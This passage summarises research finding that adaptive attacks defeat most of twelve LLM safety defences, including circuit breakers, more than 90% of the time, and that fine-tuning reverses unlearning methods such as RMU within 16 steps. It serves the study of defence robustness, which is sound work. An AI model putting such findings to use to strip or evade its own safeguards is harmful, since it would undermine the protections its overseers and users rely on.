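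Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 found that attackers can exploit both weaknesses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attackers who can change the weights have an easier task. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested a range of unlearned models, some trained with RMU or the circuit-breaker loss, and found that fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning test of an RMU model is consistent with this result.
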